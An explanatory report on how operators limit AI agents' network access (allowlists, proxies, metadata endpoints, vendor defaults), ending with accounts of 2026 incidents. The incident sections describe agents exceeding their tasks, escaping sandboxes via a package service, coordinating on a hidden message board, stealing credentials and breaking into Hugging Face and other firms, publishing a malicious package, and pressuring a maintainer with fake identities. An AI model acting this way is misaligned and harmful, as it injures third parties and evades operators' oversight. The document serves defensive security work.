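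The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* faces the same problem, since it regulates models and not deployments. Its glossary treats versions of a model with different tools as versions of one model. The provider describes the model's affordances and expected uses in a report to the EU's AI Office. This works fairly well for tools the provider supplies, but less well for an agent that a customer connects to an internal database, because the safety chapter does not bind the customer and the provider may never hear about the database.

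### Whether reach and capability are independent

Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and available affordances "orthogonal", meaning that one can change while the other stays the same. A reach budget relies on a similar independence, because allotting an agent one package registry does little to limit its reach if the agent can get further connections for itself.

The same paper qualifies the claim by adding that very high capability may bring wider affordances, since highly capable systems are more attractive to thieves and more likely to be able to copy themselves out of a developer's computers. It also describes a dangerous system that can reach the outside only through a terminal it shares with researchers. If it were capable enough, it might manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities would be dangerously large even though its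 contextual ones were small. Stix and colleagues likewise advise planning for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances. OpenAI's agents have already gained reach by a more technical route, through the flaw that let them onto the internet in July 2026.

Skill also depends on reach. An agent with a browser can operate an unfamiliar program after looking up its manual. In Sharkey and colleagues' scheme, an operator who pastes the manual into the standing prompt has changed the system's absolute capabilities, while an agent that downloads the manual has only used an affordance. The text is identical and the effect is presumably much the same, so absolute capabilities and affordances are independent partly because of how the scheme defines them.

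The correlation between reach and capability is a serious objection to any profile that lists them as unrelated facts, but it is a poor reason to merge them. Doctors measure both height and weight even though those are correlated too.

A little notation shows what an operator would need to track. Let G be the reach that the operator has given an agent, assuming every barrier works. Let R(M, G) be the reach that a model M could obtain if it started from G. Then

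G ⊆ R(M, G)

For a weak model, the two sets may be equal. If the operator swaps in a stronger model, R(M, G) may grow even though G and every network setting stay the same. Network analysis can help estimate G, but estimating R(M, G) also requires some idea of how good the model is at finding flaws and persuading people. An operator should therefore review an agent's reach after upgrading its model.

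### What the label changes in practice

A company deciding how well to guard a model's weights should consider what the model could do with extensive tools. A thief could run the model outside the company's firewall and connect it to anything, so the reach of the company's own agents hardly matters. If the model's capability profile counted reach as a capability, a model that had only run offline would look less capable than it is, and the company might guard it too lightly.

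Calling reach an affordance creates a different danger, that people will treat it as a configuration detail. A network engineer could then open a connection without telling anyone responsible for safety. Sharkey and colleagues try to prevent this by recommending audits of proposed changes to a system's affordances, with risk assessments, scenario planning and tests. They would audit more as either capabilities or affordances grow. A coding agent may need a new documentation site every week, which would make a full audit for each new line in an allowlist unworkable, so an operator would have to reserve the heavier checks for changes that add a lot of reach.

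Whether reach is classed as a capability, an affordance or a permission can also determine which rules apply. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, companies set risk tiers, which are levels of risk that call for particular safeguards. They must define these tiers by model capabilities and may add other suitable metrics. If a company gives an existing model a browser, the model may stay in the same tier, because its ability to use one has not changed.

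The Code also requires companies to update their report to the AI Office when they have reason to think that a material change, such as access to additional tools, has undermined their case for the model's safety. If a company makes the change deliberately, it must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the updated version. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the Code's attention to affordances as an advance on what companies had been doing.

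Separate labels also help in choosing a remedy. Reducing a model's capability usually means more training, with uncertain results, while narrowing its reach may take one firewall rule. Stix and colleagues concentrate on deployment context, affordances and permissions because researchers still understand too little about how capabilities and propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) contribute to loss of control. They advise asking whether the task needs an affordance at all, then considering every action it could enable and using permissions to limit the harmful ones.

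The most workable approach seems to be to list reach under its own heading in the agent's profile and use "capability" only for what the model can do with a stated set of tools. For the invoice agent, the profile would record that the model can operate a bank's website, that this agent has a connection to one bank, and that it may view balances but not move money. It should also record whether the bank's server enforces that last limit or the operator is relying on the prompt.

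## How access to internal services and the internet is limited

A profile may record that an agent can contact one bank and nothing else, but that is only true if something on the network blocks all other connections, both to the internet and to machines inside the operator's own network. The internal connections are easier to forget because they often work without anyone having to enable them.

### Services that accept any internal caller

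Companies have long put a firewall between their own machines and the internet and paid less attention to traffic behind it. A build server or an internal wiki may accept any request from a private address, because the people who set it up assumed that only colleagues could send one. This saves the work of creating accounts and keys for every small tool. But an agent in a sandbox on the same network may also have a private address, in which case the wiki can't distinguish its requests from an employee's.

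A laptop can have the same problem on a small scale. Developers often run programs on their laptops that accept requests from the same machine without a password. In its October 2026 documentation for Claude Code's local sandbox, Anthropic warns about a Mac setting that lets sandboxed commands contact all such programs. One of these programs, such as a debugger, could then act for the agent outside the sandbox.

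The remedy is to make each service check who is calling. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports this as one result of a security drive that began in April 2026. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate, and the company has retired some of the services its workloads shared. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives similar advice for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. It says agents and their tool servers should use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends prove who they are. The paper argues from the design of its framework and reports no measurements of how well the framework works.

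An identity check protects a service from an agent that has no valid identity, but it fails if the agent can obtain a credential that belongs to something else.

### What a metadata endpoint hands out

An agent can pick up a credential from the metadata endpoint, which is at 169.254.169.254 on Amazon's cloud and several others. The endpoint can return the machine's name and network settings, the script the machine ran when it first started, and temporary keys for the machine's role. A role is a named set of permissions, such as permission to read the files in a particular storage folder. The original version of the endpoint required no password because its designers made much the same assumption as the wiki's owners made about their network, that only legitimate software on the machine would contact it.

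A rule in the company's outer firewall can't protect the endpoint, because routers don't forward traffic for this address and requests never reach the firewall. Each machine that uses the address reaches its own endpoint, so if an agent gets a proxy to fetch from it, the proxy receives the keys for the proxy's role, which may be broader than the agent's. The block therefore has to be on the agent's machine and in every service that fetches things for the agent.

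A single access key can widen an agent's reach more than a long list of addresses. Suppose an agent can contact 200 internal machines, nearly all of which answer with a login page. If it then gets a key that can read every storage folder the company owns, it can copy the company's files, even though the list of machines it can contact has barely changed. If the key can also edit firewall rules or create new keys, the agent can give itself most of the access it still lacks. Podala Narasimha therefore withholds from agents any permission to read stored secrets, issue tokens for other accounts or change access rules, since each leads directly to more privilege.

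Operators can also limit the credentials available to an agent. Podala Narasimha recommends tokens that expire quickly and work with only one service, and no credentials at all in the sandboxes where agents run code they have written. The evaluation organisation METR keeps model credentials out of the agent's environment on its testing platform, Hawk. A separate trusted program makes all the calls to the model, using a short-lived token rather than the model provider's key.

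Claude Code's local sandbox can keep keys from the agent much as the cloud version does, by giving commands a placeholder that its proxy replaces with the real key. This protects only credentials that someone has listed. According to Anthropic, the sandbox has no built-in list, and by default its commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials.

### The Capital One breach

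In 2019 an intruder copied data on credit card customers and applicants from the cloud storage of Capital One, a US bank. Capital One estimated that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The stolen data included about 140,000 US social security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers. The intruder used a misconfigured firewall machine to obtain that machine's temporary keys from its metadata endpoint, then used the keys to list and copy files in the bank's storage. Willkie's *Capital One announces data breach; FBI arrests suspected hacker* (2019) reports that an outside security researcher told the bank about the weakness on 17 July.

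A firewall has little need to read a bank's customer files. With a narrower role, the same configuration error would have exposed far less.

In November 2019 Amazon introduced a second version of its metadata service. It requires a program to request a session token, using a type of request that misconfigured proxies and firewalls usually don't pass on, and then to include the token in every request for data. The older version stayed available, so customers had to choose to require the new one. The change helps against an outsider who can only get a machine to relay a simple request, but much less against an agent with a shell on that machine, because the agent can carry out both steps itself. Amazon also limited how far the token can travel across the network, which can keep it from reaching a container on the machine.

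### Advice from 2026 on internal addresses

The 2026 guidance mostly favours letting agents reach only the internal destinations that somebody has listed. In Podala Narasimha's design, agents and their sandboxes start with no connections in either direction. The agent then gets access to the cluster's name directory, the model, and a gateway that checks each tool request, but not to the interface that controls Kubernetes. To restart a service, it sends a request through the gateway to a tool server that holds the credential.

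Codex has an optional proxy with a similar rule. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the proxy blocks the machine's own addresses, private ranges and the link-local range that contains the metadata endpoint. A broad wildcard in the allowlist does not lift the block, so a developer who wants the agent to use a local database has to list its exact address.

Restricting an agent to permitted domain names does not reliably keep it away from internal machines, because a domain's owner decides which numeric address the name leads to, and that address could belong to a machine inside the company. Codex's proxy and Claude Code's therefore both look up the name and check the address. Codex refuses a permitted name that leads to a private address. Claude Code refuses the metadata endpoint and the user's own machine, but it connects to a permitted name at an address such as 10.0.0.5,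 where a company's internal code store might be. Anthropic's choice suits developers who work with internal services every day, though it leaves them more to get right. Claude Code added this check recently, and earlier versions connected to whatever address a permitted name led to.

The address can change between the check and the connection. OpenAI calls its check "best-effort" and advises adding controls at a lower layer of the network if someone might tamper with the lookup. Wang and Zheng's sandbox avoids this problem by fixing each address at the start.

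Instructing the model not to use internal addresses is a poor substitute for blocking them. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a test application whose language model could make web requests from the server, and tried to misdirect seven models. Their success rate varied substantially between models. An operator who relied on the model to resist such attempts would have to test it again after every upgrade, whereas a network rule applies equally whichever model is used.

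### Refusing by default

Podala Narasimha cites Simon Willison's observation that serious harm usually requires an agent to combine untrusted input, access to something sensitive, and a way to communicate outside or change things. Removing any one of these greatly limits what a successful prompt injection can do. An agent that triages customer emails can't easily give up the untrusted input or the sensitive data, so the remaining option is to restrict its outbound connections.

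*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), from the company General Reasoning, gives an unusually detailed public account of outbound controls. The researchers trained a model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents on tasks from 147 environments, many of them in programming. The agents looked for shortcuts. In one set of bug-fixing tasks, the published repair was still in the project's version history, so the researchers removed it. An audit after that change found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions got the project or the repair from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest.

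Blocking only GitHub would have repeated the mistake, because the repair was also available elsewhere. The researchers turned the network off for tasks that could run without it. For tasks that needed packages or trained models from the internet, they wrote policies under which the proxy rejects any request that no rule allows. As Saltzer and Schroeder argued, mistakes in this kind of policy tend to get noticed, in this case because downloads fail.

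Anthropic's own computing clusters now also block all outbound traffic unless someone has made an exception. Anthropic asks for stricter limits from outside organisations that test its models for hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. It asks them to allow only one outside connection from their test environments by default, to the model's own interface, and to verify this limit before every evaluation.

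### Rules for hosts, paths and request types

Once connections are blocked by default, an operator allows those the task needs, usually by listing permitted hosts. Podala Narasimha recommends listing hostnames rather than IP addresses, because the addresses behind a large service keep changing. Another reason, from Wang and Zheng, is that one address can serve many customers, so a rule that allows an address for one site may also allow an attacker's site.

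Products differ in how broad an allowlist entry can be. METR's platform accepts only exact hosts and refuses wildcards such as `*.example.com`. Codex accepts wildcards, including a single asterisk, which allows every public host that no other rule denies. Codex cloud also offers a preset of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. OpenAI says a custom list may take trial and error. A preset avoids this, but many of its domains will be irrelevant to any given task.

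Access rules that match only the host can also be too coarse. Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, serves both from the same host. Some of the machine-learning tasks in Avalon-M1 required a trained model from the site, but the datasets there might reveal the answer. Zarov and colleagues therefore allowed model downloads and blocked datasets, using rules that match the host, the path (the part of a web address after the host) and the method (the type of request).

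Each policy is an ordered list. Its own rules come first, followed by ready-made groups for common package registries, and then the default refusal. If the first matching rule settles the matter, the decision on a request q is

decision(q) = the action of the first rule that q matches, or "refuse" if q matches none

Tasks in the programming language Go show why the order matters. Go programmers get libraries from a public module proxy, a server that holds copies of many projects. That server also holds later versions of the very project the agent is supposed to repair, with the repair already in them, and copies under other owners' names. The policy denies all of these before it allows the registry:

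| Request | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated library from the module proxy | Ready-made group for Go | Allowed |
| A later version of the project under repair | Denial of the project's own path | Refused |
| A copy of the project under another owner | Denial of known copies | Refused |
| A page on a programming forum | None | Refused by default |

If the Go group were at the top, the later version would get through. Codex avoids this kind of error by giving a denial precedence wherever it appears in the list, but this also means that nobody can make a small exception to a broad denial.

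Network rules can also restrict which HTTP methods an agent uses, so that it can fetch data but not submit changes in the usual way. Codex cloud has an option to allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which retrieve things or check what a server supports, and block the methods normally used to submit or delete something. An agent could then read a project's public bug reports but not file one in the usual way. The option limits changes to other people's systems more than it limits leaks, since even a request for a page sends some information to the server.

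A proxy can apply rules on paths and methods only if it can read the request, and most web traffic is encrypted. The Avalon-M1 proxy therefore decrypts each request, checks it, and encrypts it again. Wang and Zheng make this optional because the sandbox has to accept the proxy's certificate. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting does, but to insert credentials rather than filter content. A proxy that decrypts traffic has access to every password and document that passes through it, so a break-in there would be serious.

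### Changing the rules when setup ends

An agent's task may need broad network access for two minutes and almost none for the next two hours. Codex cloud has internet access during setup but, by default, not while the agent works. OpenAI also removes secrets before the agent starts, including any key the setup script needs for a private package store.

A program started during setup could keep a connection open after the network policy changes, and a firewall rule that checks only new connections would let the program keep using it. Zarov and colleagues therefore close every connection made under the setup policy, including those still waiting for a reply. The command that changes the policy finishes only when the new rules are in force, and the agent's first command comes after that. The policy can change again later, because grading the finished work may need access that the agent should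 not have.

Setup and work aren't always separate. A coding agent may install a package halfway through a task, run the tests, and find that it needs another. Wang and Zheng's sandbox lets the surrounding software watch for transitions, such as from installing packages to running tests, and cut off network access when they happen.

Claude Code grants access more narrowly in its "auto" mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews commands. The agent names the hosts that a command needs, and the reviewer judges the command and hosts together. Only that command can reach the approved hosts, and only while it runs. In the ordinary mode, if a user approves a host and chooses not to be asked again, the host stays permitted in future sessions. After a few months, an agent could have a long list of permitted hosts that no current task needs.

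### Audit mode and volume limits

A new policy will almost certainly block something legitimate, because programs contact hosts that their users have never heard of, such as a separate server for large files. The Avalon-M1 proxy has an audit mode that logs the requests a policy would refuse but lets them through. An operator can run typical tasks for a week, read the log, add the missing legitimate hosts to the policy and then start blocking.

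During that week, the agent still has all the access that the policy is meant to remove. Audit mode therefore suits tasks whose agents already had that access, but it is a bad way to start with a new and more capable model. It also needs an end date, because a log-only policy can look much like an enforced one on a settings page.

The log doesn't always show why an agent made a request. An agent in training that requests a file from GitHub might be fetching a library or the answer to its task, so whoever writes the access rule has to know the task. Every one to three days, Zarov and colleagues checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions in their training records, and they confirmed findings in the raw logs before acting on them.

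Rules on destinations also don't limit how much data an agent sends. An agent allowed to send error reports to a service could send a few kilobytes a day or a whole customer database. OpenAI has put "volumetric detection", or monitoring for unusual amounts of traffic, on the approved connections of its research network. An operator could also cap the amount and treat the cap as part of the agent's budget.

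### A barrier the agent cannot change

In the Avalon-M1 environments, the agents have root access inside their sandbox, so they can replace almost any file there, including the programs that a check would use. Zarov and colleagues therefore trust nothing in the sandbox and keep the network rules outside it, in a proxy and a Kubernetes network policy. They applied the same reasoning to grading when they decided against moving the agents' code to the server that grades it. The move would have kept the agents from tampering with the checks, but that server has network access and holds the reference answers.

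The researchers saw agents probing the platform in 25 environments. The agents could see the names of some internal services in the sandbox's settings, but the researchers found no case in which an agent obtained a credential. This is mildly reassuring about one platform and one mid-sized model, though a stronger model might have done more with the same names.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, classifies isolation along three axes in its sandboxing toolkit for Inspect, its evaluation software. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to or damaging the machine that hosts the sandbox. Network isolation controls the model's interaction with outside systems, including the internet. An environment can be strong on one axis and weak on another. For example, a virtual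 machine with an open internet connection protects the host well but leaves outside systems exposed.

A proxy can refuse only the requests that pass through it, so a network policy commonly blocks every other route. The two mechanisms then form a single barrier, and a flaw in the proxy alone may be enough to let an agent out. A second barrier would also limit where the proxy itself can connect, like the separate firewall around the package mirror in the earlier example.

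The benefit depends on the barriers failing separately. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each fails by itself during some period, and c the chance of one event that defeats both, such as an engineer loading the same wrong list into each. Then

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂

If, for illustration, two barriers each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Adding a common cause that defeats both 1 time in 1,000 raises the chance of both failing to about 1 in 900. Nearly all of that risk comes from the common cause, so strengthening either barrier would hardly help. This calculation also treats failures as accidents, which is optimistic when an agent may be looking for them over thousands of runs.

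Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" in its cyber evaluations, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier can block the action, end the task and alert a person. A mistake in the network settings would not necessarily disable it.

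### What Claude Code and Codex do by default

Ordinary products include these controls, but only some are on by default. The table compares the defaults for shell commands, as described in the vendors' 2026 documentation.

| | Claude Code on a laptop | Codex on a laptop | Codex cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On | On, in a container that OpenAI runs |
| Network in the sandbox | No host permitted at first | Off | Open during setup, then off |
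| How access widens | The user approves a host, or lists it in advance | The user approves a command, or turns the network on | Somebody changes the environment's settings |

The empty allowlist in Claude Code protects only people who have turned the sandbox on. If the sandbox can't start, for example, because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless it is configured to stop. The sandbox does not run on native Windows. An organisation can centrally require the sandbox and prevent developers from adding hosts to the allowlist, but it has to configure these restrictions.

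Codex starts out stricter, with network access for local commands turned off. But a developer who turns it on gets an unrestricted connection, because the proxy that applies destination rules is a separate feature and is also off by default. Turning on the proxy alone does not grant network access. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that combines file and network rules in named profiles. An organisation can decide which profiles its staff may select, so work on a public website could run under different network rules from work on the payroll system.

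The limits also cover less than a user might think. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so its domain list does not limit the built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules. GitHub says the firewall for its Copilot agent similarly covers processes the agent starts through its shell tool, but not the servers that connect the agent to outside services or the steps that prepare the environment. To put a single limit on all of these, a user has to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine whose network they control.

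A sandboxed agent should also be unable to edit its own limits. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to its settings files, even if the user has made the surrounding folder writable. If the user turns off the sandbox's file limits to get a program working, this protection is lost, and Anthropic warns that a command could then widen its own access on the next run.

### OpenAI's network after July 2026

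OpenAI's research environment already had several of these controls before its agents got out through a package service in July 2026. Each run had its own container, which fetched packages from internal mirrors. Some containers could also read web pages through a service called WebCache, under central rules that were stricter for some workloads than for others. These controls left open an indirect route out through the mirrors.

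The new architecture assumes that an agent may take control of a workload, a service or a whole machine, including through an unknown flaw. OpenAI now uses technical controls to block both direct and transitive internet access for high-risk or untrusted workloads. These workloads may use only a cached internet service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads can get case-by-case approval for that service to fetch live pages.

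High-risk code has to run in virtual machines behind two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one across the wider cluster. Each layer limits which internal and external destinations the code can reach. Gateways and independent firewalls enforce these limits. Further controls are meant to stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own boundary or opening a new network path. If these controls work, they remove one of the likelier ways for both layers to fail together.

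OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these workloads can still reach. This is probably the most important change, given how the agents got out. A second firewall around the sandbox would have done little to stop them if it had still let a flawed package service connect to the internet.

OpenAI's stated aim is that even if an agent takes over an entire cluster, there should be "minimal, if any, paths outward". For detection, the company is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program would touch, and automated probes that check whether the controls still work. Some of this work was still under way when OpenAI described it, and the company has not published test results showing how close the network comes to the aim.

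The cached internet service is supposed to give high-risk workloads only stored pages, but it can fetch live pages for other workloads. If the same servers do both, the ban on transitive access depends on them distinguishing the workloads correctly every time. It would be safer to give high-risk workloads a separate copy of the service, on machines that have no route to the internet.

### Work that fails, and allowed services that leak

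Strict network limits stop some ordinary tools from working. In Claude Code's local sandbox, most database programs can't connect even to a permitted host, because they ignore the proxy, which is the only route out. Docker doesn't work there, and neither does SSH, the usual way to log in securely to another machine. On a Mac, Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, can't use SSH to fetch or send work.

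The documented fix for a command that doesn't work in the sandbox is often to run it outside, where it has the user's full access to files and the network. A developer whose script needs one database connection may therefore remove both the file and network limits on that script, which the agent may be able to edit. The agent can also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, a person or a second model decides whether to allow the retry, or the command runs without approval. An organisation can disable these retries, but then more tasks fail.

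Clear refusals make blocked access a little less disruptive. The Avalon-M1 proxy returns an error with the reason, so tools stop at once instead of waiting for a reply. Claude Code tells the agent which host it blocked, so the agent can report the problem, although it may also look for a workaround. Anthropic says that agents often look for workarounds when a task is impossible, and asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that each challenge has a solution. The same check would make sense for a network policy, with somebody completing the task under the agent's rules before the agent tries it.

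A permitted service can also do more than the operator intended. A company may allow `github.com` so that its agent can download code, but anyone can open an account there, and Anthropic warns that such broad domains can be used to send data out. An internal mirror avoids this problem but may have a flaw of its own, as OpenAI's did.

The filter is also software and can have flaws. A proxy that does not decrypt traffic relies on the host name the program supplies, and Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach hosts outside the list. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that researchers had found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product, that could let an agent send data beyond the approved destinations. GitHub warns customers that sophisticated attacks may get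 past the Copilot firewall and tells them not to treat it as a complete security solution.

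## What happened when agents reached systems they were not meant to

Controls like these have failed, and some operators have relied on barriers that did not exist. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that agents they were testing or training had acted against outside organisations. Some agents connected through a service they were allowed to use, some through a route left open by mistake, and some had internet access because the operator intended it. In one test, the agent got out because it had been instructed to.

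Most of these agents were doing cybersecurity exercises. Their operators had switched off safeguards that come with the public versions of the models, to measure the models' full capabilities. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would attack somebody, but better evidence of what an agent can do with a network connection.

### Through an allowed service: OpenAI and Hugging Face

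OpenAI intended these agents to have very little network reach. They could use the internal package service, which was itself online, and in some training runs they could also use WebCache, a web-page service. Agents working on separate tasks had no approved way to communicate.

The trouble began with tasks that the agents could not do. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying for a long time and tried to get online through the package service. It failed, but the attempt left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a database file left a note in the service asking others to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. They did not have to exploit a flaw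 to do this, because their shared credential for downloading software also let them write files.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the package service that let them reach the internet. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run used WebCache, which OpenAI had given them, to find six access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used the tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode led to the July intrusion, but the episode shows that closing the flaw would not have been enough to keep agents out of systems they were not meant to reach.

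An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. On 27 June, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the package service, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

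Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package service caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and found the unauthorised administrator access. Staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and brought a rebuilt service online. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

The agents found another way to reach the internet through the rebuilt service. They reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the service came online, and had a new message board by that evening. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, as most companies would after a break-in, but the agents could still reach the service, and the service could still reach the internet.

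On 10 July an agent found 14 more exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems and ran their own code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets for the site. They took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

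In July updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four customer accounts on four other companies' services. They relayed traffic and staged files through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. The agents also turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

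Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and stopped it, and the company announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving the package service's credentials. Investigators connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

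OpenAI's decisive alert came 11 days after the agents got back onto the internet and eight days after the intrusion began. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, so if they had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of the intrusion only from Hugging Face.

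### Why so many agents took part

Two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their findings, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched in these experiments never took part.

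The agents that did take part mostly had something in common. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. We can compare the chance that an unsolved task came up with the chance for any other task:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed. Being stuck may not fully explain the difference, because stuck agents also tend to work for longer, which gives them more time to come across the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to join it. Both explanations suggest that an impossible task makes an open or weakly guarded connection more dangerous.

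According to OpenAI's July account, the agents broke into Hugging Face to find solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many agents had already obtained an answer in an unintended way and believed the scoring would reject it. This second explanation seems better supported because it is based on a large sample of the agents' own messages and reasoning. The agents were wrong about the scoring, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its answer, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

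Some agents read the board, decided that the activity was unethical and left. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and went along with it anyway, partly because they were inclined to help other agents.

The message board made each agent's reach depend on what the other agents had found. An agent that could never have discovered the route to the internet by itself could read about it there. This is the shared-storage problem at a much larger scale, and an operator who assessed each container separately would have missed it.

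### Through a connection left open: Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. The company began the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the end of 24 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs reviewed had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

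All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds cybersecurity exercises. The agents had to find a hidden flag in a simulated network and were meant to reach only that network. They could reach the whole internet, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the configuration. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had no internet access, and neither company knew that this was false.

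The most serious harm came from four runs of one exercise with Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. When the agents struggled to reach the simulated target, they found the real company online and broke into its systems. They took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

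In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry PyPI. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them. One vendor's scanner exposed its credentials, which the model used to get into the vendor's live database. The vendor had no connection to the exercise, and the model did not know of it when publishing the package. Even a careful map of the hosts the agent contacted directly would have left this vendor out, because its scanner installed the package from PyPI.

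In the remaining case, an internal research model could not reach its simulated target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had made contact with two of them, and neither had detected the activity.

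In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident. In a January 2026 run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

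The first search had covered runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, but the set it missed turned out to have had access too. An operator that decides which logs to read based on its beliefs about network access can miss the runs where those beliefs are wrong.

### Through access granted on purpose: AISI's test

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access in a test that compared two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, staff opened the connection so that agents could download the tools they needed. Staff did not expect the agents to use it against real people.

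In 10 runs between 25 and 28 July, agents reached systems they were not meant to. AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages and files to real people, some of which contained malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

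AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, although it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It acknowledges that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI had no monitor on the test itself as it ran, and thinks one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

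An allowlist limited to the tools' download sites would probably have prevented most of this, and AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The network settings stayed the same, but R(M, G), the reach a model could obtain from a given starting point, increased, as did the harm a model could do with that reach.

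### The Medicare portal and a German wiki

Two other OpenAI cases are harder to classify. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, which publishes data about the public health insurance system. Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. This happened during a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

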